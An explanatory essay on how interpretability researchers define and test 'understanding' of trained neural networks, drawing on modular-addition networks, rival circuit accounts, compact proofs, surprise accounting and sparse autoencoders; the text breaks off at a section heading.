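# What it means to understand a trained neural network: working tests and strict definitions

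## What there is to understand, and two ways to define "understand"

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Programmers write a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the network until most of its outputs are right, but nobody writes the rules the network follows. Anyone with access to the network can read all of these numbers, yet the researchers who build such networks commonly say they do not understand how the networks work. The field of interpretability tries to work this out.

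The field has struggled to define "understand" from early on. In practice, researchers count a network, or a concept inside it, as understood when people can apply their account of it correctly in many situations, whether to predict what the network will do, change it with the intended result, teach someone else, or find a fault. Critics answer that nobody has strictly defined "understand", and that researchers can't know whether they have reached a goal they can't define.

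### A hundred lines of code and millions of weights

A unit in a neural network takes in a few numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative results with zero. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the sum is 1 − 3 = −2, so the unit outputs 0. If the second weight were +1, it would output 4. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training determines the weights, which stay fixed from one input to the next once the network is trained. The activations are the numbers the network computes afresh for each input.

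Training usually starts from random weights. The program runs the network on some examples and measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. It then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this many times. People choose the network's layout, the measure of error and the examples, but training sets the weights. People therefore specify how models learn but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of research on the internal workings of networks.

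In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) start from this gap. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Lillicrap and Kording understand those lines, and so do their students. The trained network has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording can read all of them and compute any activation, so in one sense they have a complete description of the network. Yet they cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing at the weights.

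Pointing at the weights does not help a person understand a network. Suppose a small network has one million weights and uses each of them once per photograph. A person doing one multiplication a second, without sleep, would need about eleven and a half days to work through a single photograph. They would then have its label, but no better idea of what the network would do with the next photograph. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, first published in 2016, uses the word "simulatability" for the condition that a person can step through every calculation in a reasonable time. Large networks plainly fail this condition. Lipton pointed out that big decision trees and linear models with very many inputs also fail it, although people often describe both kinds of model as interpretable by nature.

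The full record arguably does explain each output, since the output follows from the input and the weights by arithmetic. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) accept this in *What is Interpretability?*. They go through four standard philosophical accounts of explanation, including the one on which we explain an event by deducing it from laws and circumstances, and argue that all four apply to networks as they would to any other phenomenon. On their view, an explanation that gets longer is still an explanation, but it becomes harder to understand. Interpretation is then the work of turning one explanation into another that people can understand better. This seems right, and it means the problem is that researchers can make almost no use of the explanation they already have for every output.

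Lillicrap and Kording think the missing ingredient is compactness. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a player who follows just three rules cannot lose. Nobody knows a similarly short set of rules for Go, and any small set leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. They expect networks with broad, human-like abilities to resemble Go, more because of the world than because of the networks. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. Such facts can't be derived from a principle, so a system that knows as much has to store them one by one. Engineering evidence at the time supported this view. Networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, could not easily be shrunk below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not make sense of even the shrunken versions.

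They also said that a good intermediate description would let a programmer write a strong image recogniser or Go player directly in ordinary code, with no training. Few engineers or biologists could meet an equivalent standard for the things they are commonly said to understand.

The claim that understanding requires compactness rests largely on practitioners' intuitions, and it comes with the qualifier "at least so far". The doubt about whether a compact description exists is better supported, but it concerns whole networks that do complicated things. A network may store a million unconnected facts and still carry out one task in a way that can be described on a page. Much of the research since 2019 has studied single tasks and single concepts, where the argument is much weaker.

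### Three meanings of "understanding a network"

The phrase covers several things, and people can understand one without understanding the others. One is the training procedure. Lillicrap and Kording say that they undeniably understand the code, whereas Lipton wrote of the optimisation methods behind modern networks that "we do not understand how they work". The two statements are compatible. Lillicrap and Kording can teach the procedure and adapt it to new problems. Lipton had in mind an advance proof that the procedure will succeed on an untried problem, which nobody could supply for networks.

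A person can also understand the trained network itself, meaning what its particular weights and activations do and how they produce its behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal parts and what they compute. Its practitioners look for features, which are patterns of activation that they take to represent some property of the input, and for circuits, which are sets of connected parts that they take to carry out one task. Their main method is intervention, which means changing a part of the network and observing what changes in the output. People who argue over whether anyone understands neural networks nearly always mean this kind of understanding, and the dispute over definitions is mainly about it.

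Finally, there is the network's own understanding of a concept such as irony, as opposed to a researcher's understanding of the network. Researchers judge both by the same kind of test, which is whether correct performance extends to new questions. In the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science who works on understanding, described checking whether a system can, for instance, answer counterfactual questions, which ask what would happen if something were different. He added that he was "still hesitant to say that it's real understanding". If passing a test is different from understanding, the same doubt applies to people.

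### Strict and operational definitions

A strict definition gives conditions that every instance of a concept meets and nothing else does. An operational definition specifies the test or measurement used to decide whether a term applies.

"Can swim" is harder to define strictly than one would expect. A strict definition would have to settle whether it covers a child who keeps afloat by dog-paddling, a man who manages ten metres and then sinks, or an athlete who would drown in a cold sea. A pool attendant can leave these questions open and count anyone as a swimmer who can go fifty metres without touching the side. Two attendants will nearly always agree on the result, and the rule keeps most of the wrong people out of the deep end. But somebody who passes in warm, still water may get into trouble in waves. This is an example of what researchers call distribution shift, where later cases differ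 from the cases in the test. There is also no theory of swimming that makes fifty metres the right distance rather than forty. The attendant can admit both weaknesses and still keep the rule, without believing, as the physicist Percy Bridgman did of scientific concepts, that the test is all the words mean.

The ability account is the best-known definition of "understand" in terms of performance. On this account, to understand something is to be able to do certain things with it, such as answering new questions about it or predicting what it will do. Being able to recite an explanation is not enough, and whether someone feels they understand is irrelevant. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove defend a view of this type in *The mark of understanding* (2021), where they treat abilities as the proper mark of understanding. Other philosophers have listed the relevant abilities.

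The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), the philosopher Carl Hempel was wary of the notion of understanding because a bad explanation can satisfy the person who asked, while science needs explanations that can be tested objectively. Conspiracy theories, for example, give their believers a strong sense of understanding. De Regt later argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine understanding. Lillicrap and Kording report that nobody they know "feels" that they grasp how trained networks work, but they also say that knowing the training code lets people build useful variants. The second observation is better evidence because other people can check it.

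### A complaint as old as the field

Interpretability researchers themselves noticed that their term lacked a definition. Lipton observed that authors often called their models interpretable without saying what the word meant. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that no one had written down, or the term was ill-defined and claims made with it had a "quasi-scientific character". His reading of the literature suggested the second. The papers pursued quite different goals, including trust, the discovery of causes and fair decisions, and he concluded that "interpretability" named several ideas that researchers had to separate before they could make progress.

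Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, found that much of the evaluation then in use came down to "you'll know it when you see it". They were less alarmed than Lipton, because the notions in use seemed reasonable to people, who are the right judges of what people can follow. But those notions don't help decide, for example, whether a model that relies on few inputs is easier to understand than one that relies on few typical examples. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed operational definitions, with evidence from experiments on people. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would have to change for the model to give a different one. Where possible, they preferred to test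 people on the real task, for example by checking whether an explanation meant for doctors improves their diagnoses. They considered measures that involve no people, such as the number of inputs a model uses, most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the measure tracks something.

The review *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) still listed the missing definition as a common criticism and added a practical reason why this matters. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts by comparing its predictions with the ground truth, the correct answers known independently of the model, but they have no ground truth for explanations.

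Some engineers have responded by losing interest in the question. In *EIS II*, an essay in a series on interpretability for engineers, Stephen Casper writes that he once proposed a definition but no longer cares which one people use, because what matters to him is whether a method helps people do something they want to do with a model. He illustrates this with a parable about an image classifier that labels photographs of black people as gorillas, as a Google product did in 2015. Alice, who is very good at analyzing networks, finds the responsible neurons and weights and publishes five types of evidence for her account. When another researcher edits the network as the account suggests, it starts to label gorillas as human. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contain very few black people, has the model retrained on better data, and mostly fixes the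 fault. Casper concludes that detailed knowledge of the mechanism deserves no special privilege. The researchers in the story also don't need a theory of understanding to see that Alice's account was wrong somewhere, because the edit based on it failed.

### Five working tests

By 2026 researchers had many such checks and little agreement about which to use. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask that claims about a network's internals be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Barez, who also worked on that paper, and colleagues turn similar demands into five dimensions: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability, by which they mean usefulness to people. They hold that no single dimension is enough.

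Many methods give each part of a network a score for how much it matters. These scores are often estimates, because testing directly would require a separate run of the network for every connection. To check attribution faithfulness, researchers intervene on some of the parts and see whether the real effects agree with the estimated ones.

Completeness is the share of the behaviour that the identified parts account for. One way to measure it is to find the fraction of inputs on which disabling those parts makes a noticeable difference. An account can be correct about everything it covers and still leave much of the behaviour unexplained. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit usually accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

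A result is stable if it still holds after changes that shouldn't affect it. To test this, researchers repeat the analysis with different random starting points and slightly different settings, or reword the inputs without changing their meaning. If the analysis finds different features each time, the features may depend more on the method than on the network.

Causal validity asks whether the parts really produce the behaviour, and here the formulas are simple enough to work through. Suppose that a network answers 90 per cent of a set of questions about capital cities correctly, and that researchers believe one circuit does the work. (All numbers in this example are invented.) They disable the circuit by replacing its activations with neutral reference values, and the score falls from 0.90 to 0.18. Then

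Necessity = 1 − (score with the part disabled ÷ score of the whole network) = 1 − 0.18/0.90 = 0.80.

Next they do the reverse. They leave the circuit alone and replace the activations of everything outside it. The network now scores 0.72, so

Sufficiency = score with only the part active ÷ score of the whole network = 0.72/0.90 = 0.80.

The two results agree here only because of the numbers chosen. Networks often have several routes to the same answer. If other parts took over when the circuit was disabled, the score might fall only to 0.81, which gives a necessity of 0.10, while the circuit on its own still reached 0.72. A researcher who ran only the necessity test would dismiss a circuit that can achieve most of the network's performance by itself. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

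The ratios can also mislead when guessing is easy. On yes-or-no questions, a network with no relevant skill left still gets about half right. A fall from 0.90 to 0.50 would then mean the skill was entirely gone, but the formula gives a necessity of only 0.44. Partly for such reasons, the survey's protocol includes a comparison with randomly chosen parts of the same size. It also checks specificity, since disabling a part that every task depends on would ruin the answers about capitals too. In the example, disabling the circuit lowers the score on capitals by 0.72. If it also lowered the scores on three unrelated tasks by 0.08 each, the specificity would be 0.72/(0.72 + 0.24) = 0.75.

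Human interpretability brings back the experiments of Doshi-Velez and Kim. People try to predict the network's outputs on held-out cases, that is, on inputs that played no part in forming the explanation. Some of them have the explanation and others do not. If those with it predict 75 per cent of the outputs correctly and those without it 60 per cent, then

Explanation utility = 75% − 60% = 15 percentage points.

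The subtraction matters because people can guess a good deal about a network from common sense, and the 75 per cent includes those correct guesses. The size of the experiment also matters. If each group made only twenty predictions, a difference of 15 points would be three answers. Barez and colleagues suggest similar comparisons to test whether an explanation helps people repair errors, and a measure of whether different readers interpret an explanation the same way.

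This last dimension measures the goal, which is to help people understand, but the others are still needed because people like explanations for bad reasons as well as good ones. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often show how informative their results are to human readers and pay less attention to whether those results match what the network does, which rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones. The interventions guard against that. Tests on people are also needed because an account can be accurate in every detail and useless to everybody, as the full list of weights is.

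### The objection

The survey acknowledges that its measures are not the only correct ones, and that its thresholds, such as the accuracy that counts as success, "may lack theoretical grounding" and will need adjusting with experience. As with the pool attendant's fifty metres, the scheme does not establish whether a necessity of 0.80 is enough to say that researchers understand how the network recalls capitals, or whether they would need 0.95.

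Good scores also don't single out one account as the true one. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that several competing explanations can fit all the available evidence, even after extensive experiments, and they list what it means to understand a network mechanistically as an open problem in the field. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, find this less troubling than many researchers do. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and no single level is the real mechanism. In the same way, they argue, there may be no single correct way to divide a network into parts, and researchers should judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This advice is workable for prediction and intervention, but it also uses "understanding" as a criterion without defining it.

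The critic can accept every measurement described above and still ask what entitles researchers to say they understand the network. Disabling a circuit and counting the wrong answers shows the effect of disabling it, and asking people to guess outputs shows how well they guess. Critics who make this argument often cite Wittgenstein on the word "game", Gödel's theorems and the quarrels over how to define "woman" as evidence that strict definitions fail even for familiar or exact concepts. They ask what these tests measure if nobody can define "understand" strictly.

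## The network that learned addition modulo 113

This objection is easier to judge against a network that researchers claim to have understood from end to end. In the best-known example, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add whole numbers modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*). This is ordinary addition, except that the count starts again at 0 on reaching 113, as the hours on a clock start again after 12, so 60 + 70 gives 17.

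The network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but with a single layer. For each of the two inputs, it looks up a list of 128 learned numbers, called an embedding. A step called attention mixes the two lists, 512 units process the result, and the network scores each of the 113 possible answers. It outputs the one with the highest score.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of them and held out the rest. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, as if it had memorised a list of answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the held-out sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late jump "grokking". A list of the training answers wouldn't include answers to the nearly 9,000 held-out sums, so the network must have learned some way to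 compute them.

### Numbers as angles

Imagine a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks. If you move a pointer round by a marks and then by b marks, it stops at the mark for a + b modulo 113, because a full turn brings it back to the start. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network does its sums in this way. Its embeddings contain the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/p for each number a. Here p is 113, and k is a whole number, the frequency, which sets how many marks the pointer moves for each unit. The attention step and the 512 units then add the two angles by means of a school identity,

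cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

and the matching identity for sines. The last step compares the total with each candidate answer c:

score(c) = the sum, over a few frequencies k, of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, this happens only for the right answer.

The calculation can be done by hand for a smaller case, with p = 7 and the single frequency k = 1. If the inputs are 5 and 4, the correct answer is 9 − 7 = 2. The score for c = 2 is cos(2π × 7/7) = 1. For c = 3 it is cos(2π × 6/7), about 0.62, and for c = 5 it is cos(2π × 4/7), about −0.90. Of the other candidates, 1 scores 0.62, 0 and 4 score −0.22, and 6 scores −0.90. The correct answer therefore has the highest score, by 0.38.

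With 113 marks, one frequency gives the right answer a much smaller lead. At k = 14, an answer wrong by eight still scores 0.998, since 14 × 8 = 112 is only one mark short of a full turn. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer wrong by eight only about 1.4, because it falls elsewhere on the other frequencies' dials.

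The account is easy to communicate. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains it to philosophers in a few sentences about rotations, without listing any weights.

### Taking parts out

The formula alone proves little about how the network works. One line of code for modular addition gives the same answers without describing how the network gets them, so Nanda and colleagues needed evidence from inside the network.

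The researchers first broke the embeddings down into waves. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six had noticeable strength, and the later parts of the network made substantial use of five. The attention values and unit activations also rose and fell at regular intervals as the inputs increased. These patterns fit the account, but they would fit any other account based on waves equally well.

Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, almost exactly reproduce the weights that turn the 512 activations into scores, leaving a remainder less than 0.55 per cent of the size of the whole. If the account is right, the activations should supply these patterns with the cosine and sine of the summed angle. The predicted values explain between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance in the measured ones, and the full formula explains 95 per cent of the variance in the scores. Nanda and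 colleagues also checked each unit and found that 433 of the 512 closely follow a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

They then intervened on the network and measured the effect as loss, which is 0 when the network gives the right answer a probability of 1. A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss afterwards |
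|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the activations of the 433 units with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the terms for the summed angle in the activations | 0.000000055 |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the scores | 0.000000072 |
| Keep only the ten patterns between the units and the scores | 0.00000012 |
| Remove only those ten patterns | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss significantly, whereas removing any other frequency did not. These are the tests of necessity and sufficiency described earlier, and the account does well on both. The last row would be particularly hard to explain if the account were wrong, because removing ten directions from a space of 512 dimensions makes the network do worse than blind guessing.

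Oddly, several of the changes improved the network. Nanda and colleagues take this as confirmation, because it means the parts they left out were not helping. But it also means their formula describes a slightly better network than the one they trained. Anyone who used the formula to find where the trained network is least certain would get too favourable an answer.

The account also explained a sudden jump in the network's accuracy on held-out sums during training, although it was not made for that purpose. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at each stage of training with only the five frequencies, and how well it did without them. For about the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the angle mechanism grew, although accuracy on held-out sums hardly moved. Then the memorised answers faded and that accuracy jumped. The jump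 therefore followed a gradual change inside the network. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when such a jump would come, and they note that the analysis took a lot of manual work on one very small network.

Nanda and colleagues had described the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) disputes this, because they had shown what the 512 units produce but not how such simple units produce it. The paper argues that the units carry out a numerical integration, which means approximating the area under a curve by adding up many small pieces. Every intervention in the table had come out well before this explanation was available.

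### Clocks and pizzas

Soon after the first account appeared, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described networks that the account does not fit. Zhong and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed at a constant value. The networks with ordinary attention seemed to add angles as Nanda and colleagues had described, a method Zhong and colleagues named the "clock" algorithm. The networks with constant attention appeared to use a different method, the "pizza" algorithm.

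The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the dial. On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the point halfway between 12 and 4. The point halfway between 6 and 10 lies in the direction of 8, directly opposite 2. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and all three halfway points lie on one line through the centre. The network can therefore find the sum by identifying which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, contains the point. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. For example, 1 and 7 add up to 8, and 2 and 8 add up to 10, but the halfway point of both pairs is the centre of the clock.

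In the formula, this weakness appears as an extra factor:

pizza score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

In the example with p = 7, the numbers 5 and 4 are neighbours, so the factor lowers the right answer's score from 1 to 0.90. For 5 + 1 the numbers are nearly opposite, and the right answer scores only 0.22. The two formulas make different predictions, which Zhong and colleagues tested by stripping a network with fixed attention down to one dial at a time. The pizza formula explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, and the clock formula about 75 per cent. The stripped-down network also failed at particular distances between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. Both types of network use several dials at once to make up for the weaknesses of single dials. Some networks ran several imperfect pizzas in parallel, and some used neither formula.

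A formula for the wrong algorithm scored 75 per cent, which is within the range that Barez and colleagues give for a typical circuit, though the measurements aren't identical. Without the pizza formula for comparison, a researcher might have been satisfied with that score.

A similar dispute arose over a harder task, combining elements of a group. In mathematics, a group is a set of things with a rule for combining any two of them. One example is the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where the rule is to do one reordering after another. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the idea of adding angles to groups in general, using matrices in place of rotations. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same problem and found a different algorithm. According to them, the networks sort the reorderings into cosets, which are blocks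 whose members behave alike under the rule, like the odd and the even numbers under addition. A network is unlikely to succeed at this task by guessing. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which uses the set-up of Stander and colleagues, the network trains on 40 per cent of the 14,400 pairs, and the other 8,640 are new combinations of the same elements.

Stander and colleagues also described their reverse engineering as complete. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) then argued that both accounts had missed much of the internal structure, and offered a third that covers them both. Claims of completeness in this small area of research have not lasted long, but researchers overturned them through closer measurement, without first having to define "understand".

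### Attempts to unify the accounts

In 2025, two papers by overlapping groups of researchers argued that the networks for modular addition are more alike than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a whole number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder limits the answer to a set of candidates, and the two sets share only one number.

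A prime such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks use an approximate version of it. Each frequency picks out a group of answers that lie close together on its dial, and the other frequencies rule out the wrong answers in that group. Frequency 14, for example, can hardly separate the right answer from one that is wrong by eight. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Networks of several designs, trained on moduli of very different sizes, followed this pattern.

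At this level of description, clocks and pizzas can be two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search procedure that one programmer writes with a linked list and another with a queue. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further, concluding that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and examined the units that share a frequency as a group. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation in the values entering these units, and the values formed the disc that the pizza account predicts.

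Zhong and colleagues had nevertheless measured a real difference between their networks. They rated each network from 0 to 1, with a higher rating meaning that the score of the right answer depends less on the distance between the inputs. The clock network was rated 0.85 and the pizza network 0.17. These ratings were based on the final scores, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concentrated on an earlier stage. The two groups therefore disagree partly about what should count as the same algorithm, and that phrase is no better defined than "understand".

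All of these accounts start from circles, and *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) may explain why. It derives a closed loop of embeddings from two properties of the sum, that neither the order nor the grouping of its terms matters. If the derivation is sound, a network that has learned these properties well enough will arrange its embeddings in a loop, whatever it does with them afterwards.

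### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

The clock and pizza explanations predict different scores, so an experiment can distinguish them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for explanations that no standard test could distinguish. Their network computed "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit.

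Eighty-five different circuits did the task perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Méloux and colleagues then interpreted each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found on average more than 500 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where changing an intermediate value had exactly the effect that the algorithm predicts. They found such places for both algorithms, 159 in total. Slightly larger networks had far more explanations, and no network had only one circuit with only one reading. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one, as did training a network on several tasks at once, although that training reduced the number.

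A single unit can fit two descriptions, depending on the threshold for counting it as "on". Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The unit is an OR gate if the threshold is 0.3 and an AND gate if it is 0.7. Both labels fit, but the three activations give more information than either label.

Similarly, each of the eighty-five circuits can do the task alone, so the experiment refutes the claim, common in the field, to have found *the* circuit. Exclusive or is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, and philosophers have long argued that a finite set of cases fits many rules. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger networks might behave differently, but they think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid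 circuits in the last few layers alone.

On the ability account, whether rival explanations that pass the tests equally well amount to one understanding or several depends on what people can do with them. Someone who mistakes a pizza network for a clock understands it differently from someone who doesn't, because they will wrongly expect it to be as certain about opposite numbers as about neighbours. The remainder account and the pizza account can both be right about one network, and a person who knows both can answer more questions than a person who knows only one. Two researchers with different circuits for exclusive or can predict the same outputs, and as far as those predictions go they understand the network equally well. Their answers would differ only if they had to say what happens when a particular unit fails. Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian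 versions of classical mechanics, which assume different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results. Few people would take the existence of both versions to mean that physicists don't understand mechanics.

### Shorter proofs

If several accounts can pass, it would help to measure how much each one explains. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) do this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by using an account of how a network works to prove facts about its performance. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times more for each increase of one, and copy the number that gets the most.

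The aim is to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. Someone who knows nothing about the network can run it on all 16.8 million inputs, which takes roughly 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives the true accuracy, 99.92 per cent on average. Someone who knows part of the mechanism can skip most of the inputs, because many must turn out alike. That proof takes about 34 million operations and guarantees 95.3 per cent. For someone who knows the whole mechanism, the best of the shortest proofs takes about 2 million operations but guarantees only 70.2 per cent.

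The guarantee weakens because a proof must assume the worst case for everything the account leaves out. Suppose ten unexplained parts can each shift a score by up to 1. In practice the shifts mostly cancel, but the proof must allow for a total shift of 10. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of the same length gave better guarantees when the account matched the network more closely. With a bad account, the proof must therefore be longer or the guarantee weaker than with a good one.

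*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, judges explanations in interpretability by what philosophers call their virtues, the qualities that make one explanation better than another. They point out that a compact proof directly tests two of these, accuracy and simplicity. A more precise explanation also allows a tighter guarantee, and without an explanation of how the parts cause the behaviour, the guarantee is generally useless. Researchers therefore have a reason to prefer one explanation to another even when both predict the outputs perfectly. *Towards a unified and verified understanding* applied compact proofs to networks for group multiplication. The proofs supported the paper's account for a large share of the networks, and many of the networks that yielded no useful proof turned out not to fit the account.

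### Counting surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety, supported the research on compact proofs but considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes explanations that work more like estimates. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but it is the sensible guess until someone points out a pattern. An explanation of a network would likewise assume that its parts don't combine to produce an unlikely result unless there is some sign that they do, and it would be open to revision.

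ARC measures the quality of such an explanation in bits. An event with a chance of one in two carries one bit of surprise, one with a chance of one in four carries two, and so on. Then

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that looks random and always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, the TRUE for each of the 256 possible inputs is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is 1 bit, so the total is 256 bits. The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three times out of four on random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit and leaves about 106 bits of surprise, for a total of 107. The bottom half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the top half. An explanation that checks this gate by gate takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise, because "something or its opposite" is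 always true, so the total falls to 23.

This also addresses Lillicrap and Kording's worry about networks that store unconnected facts. ARC accepts a plain table of what a network has memorised as the explanation if no other explanation has a lower total.

In January 2026 ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, and joined a running dispute about whether complete reverse engineering is worth pursuing. *AlgZoo* offers something close to the definition that critics ask for: researchers fully understand a network when their explanation leaves no more bits of total surprise than training used to select that network. The smallest example discussed has 10 weights and finds the second-largest of two numbers. From the weights alone, ARC calculated that it should make a mistake about once in 13,000 tries, very close to the measured rate. The explanation came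 to about 40 bits, which ARC says "plausibly matches" the number training used. Nobody had measured that number, so somebody had to judge whether the explanation met the definition.

ARC thinks it more or less understands a network with 32 weights, but says it has failed to understand one with 432, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. The researchers worked out what five of its sixteen units do. Several keep track of the largest number seen so far, leaving out one recent number. The researchers used this idea to build a somewhat larger network by hand, which is 99 per cent accurate. So ARC has a description for this task that meets Lillicrap and Kording's standard. But the researchers can't match most of the trained network's units to units in the one they built, and they can't yet calculate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently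 as they can estimate it by running the network on random inputs.

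## The Golden Gate Bridge feature in a language model

The networks in ARC's collection are tiny. Commercial language models have billions of weights, and researchers who study them usually aim for less than a complete account, trying instead to show that one part of the network stands for one concept. The best-known example comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then on sale, they found a feature that they say stands for the Golden Gate Bridge.

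### How a sparse autoencoder splits activations

Examining single units reveals little about such a model because, as Anthropic explains, each concept involves many units and each unit helps to represent many concepts. Templeton and colleagues therefore assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is a set of activations that rise together in fixed proportions. They also assume that a network can hold many more directions than it has activations, because directions that overlap only slightly hardly interfere with each other. Researchers call this second assumption the superposition hypothesis.

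A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for these directions. Claude 3 Sonnet reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Halfway through its layers it has a list of activations, x, for each token. The first half of the autoencoder turns x into a much longer list, with a strength for every feature:

strength of feature i = wᵢ · x + bᵢ, or 0 if the result is negative.

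The dot stands for a weighted sum, as in any other unit. The second half tries to rebuild x from the strengths:

rebuilt x = b + (strength of feature 1 × d₁) + (strength of feature 2 × d₂) + …

Here d₁ is the direction that belongs to feature 1. Training adjusts every w, b and d to make this quantity as small as possible over many tokens:

squared distance between x and rebuilt x + λ × (sum of the strengths, each multiplied by the length of its direction).

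The first term keeps the rebuilt activations accurate, and the second keeps the number of active features low. The number λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, with the values 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activations exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 times the third, with a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the one-feature solution because its penalty is smaller.

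Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the rebuilt activations explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the real ones. In the largest autoencoder, about 65 per cent of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

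Researchers don't specify concepts such as bridges in this procedure. They name a feature afterwards by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. The name is a hypothesis that they then have to test.

### Languages, images, hints and amplification

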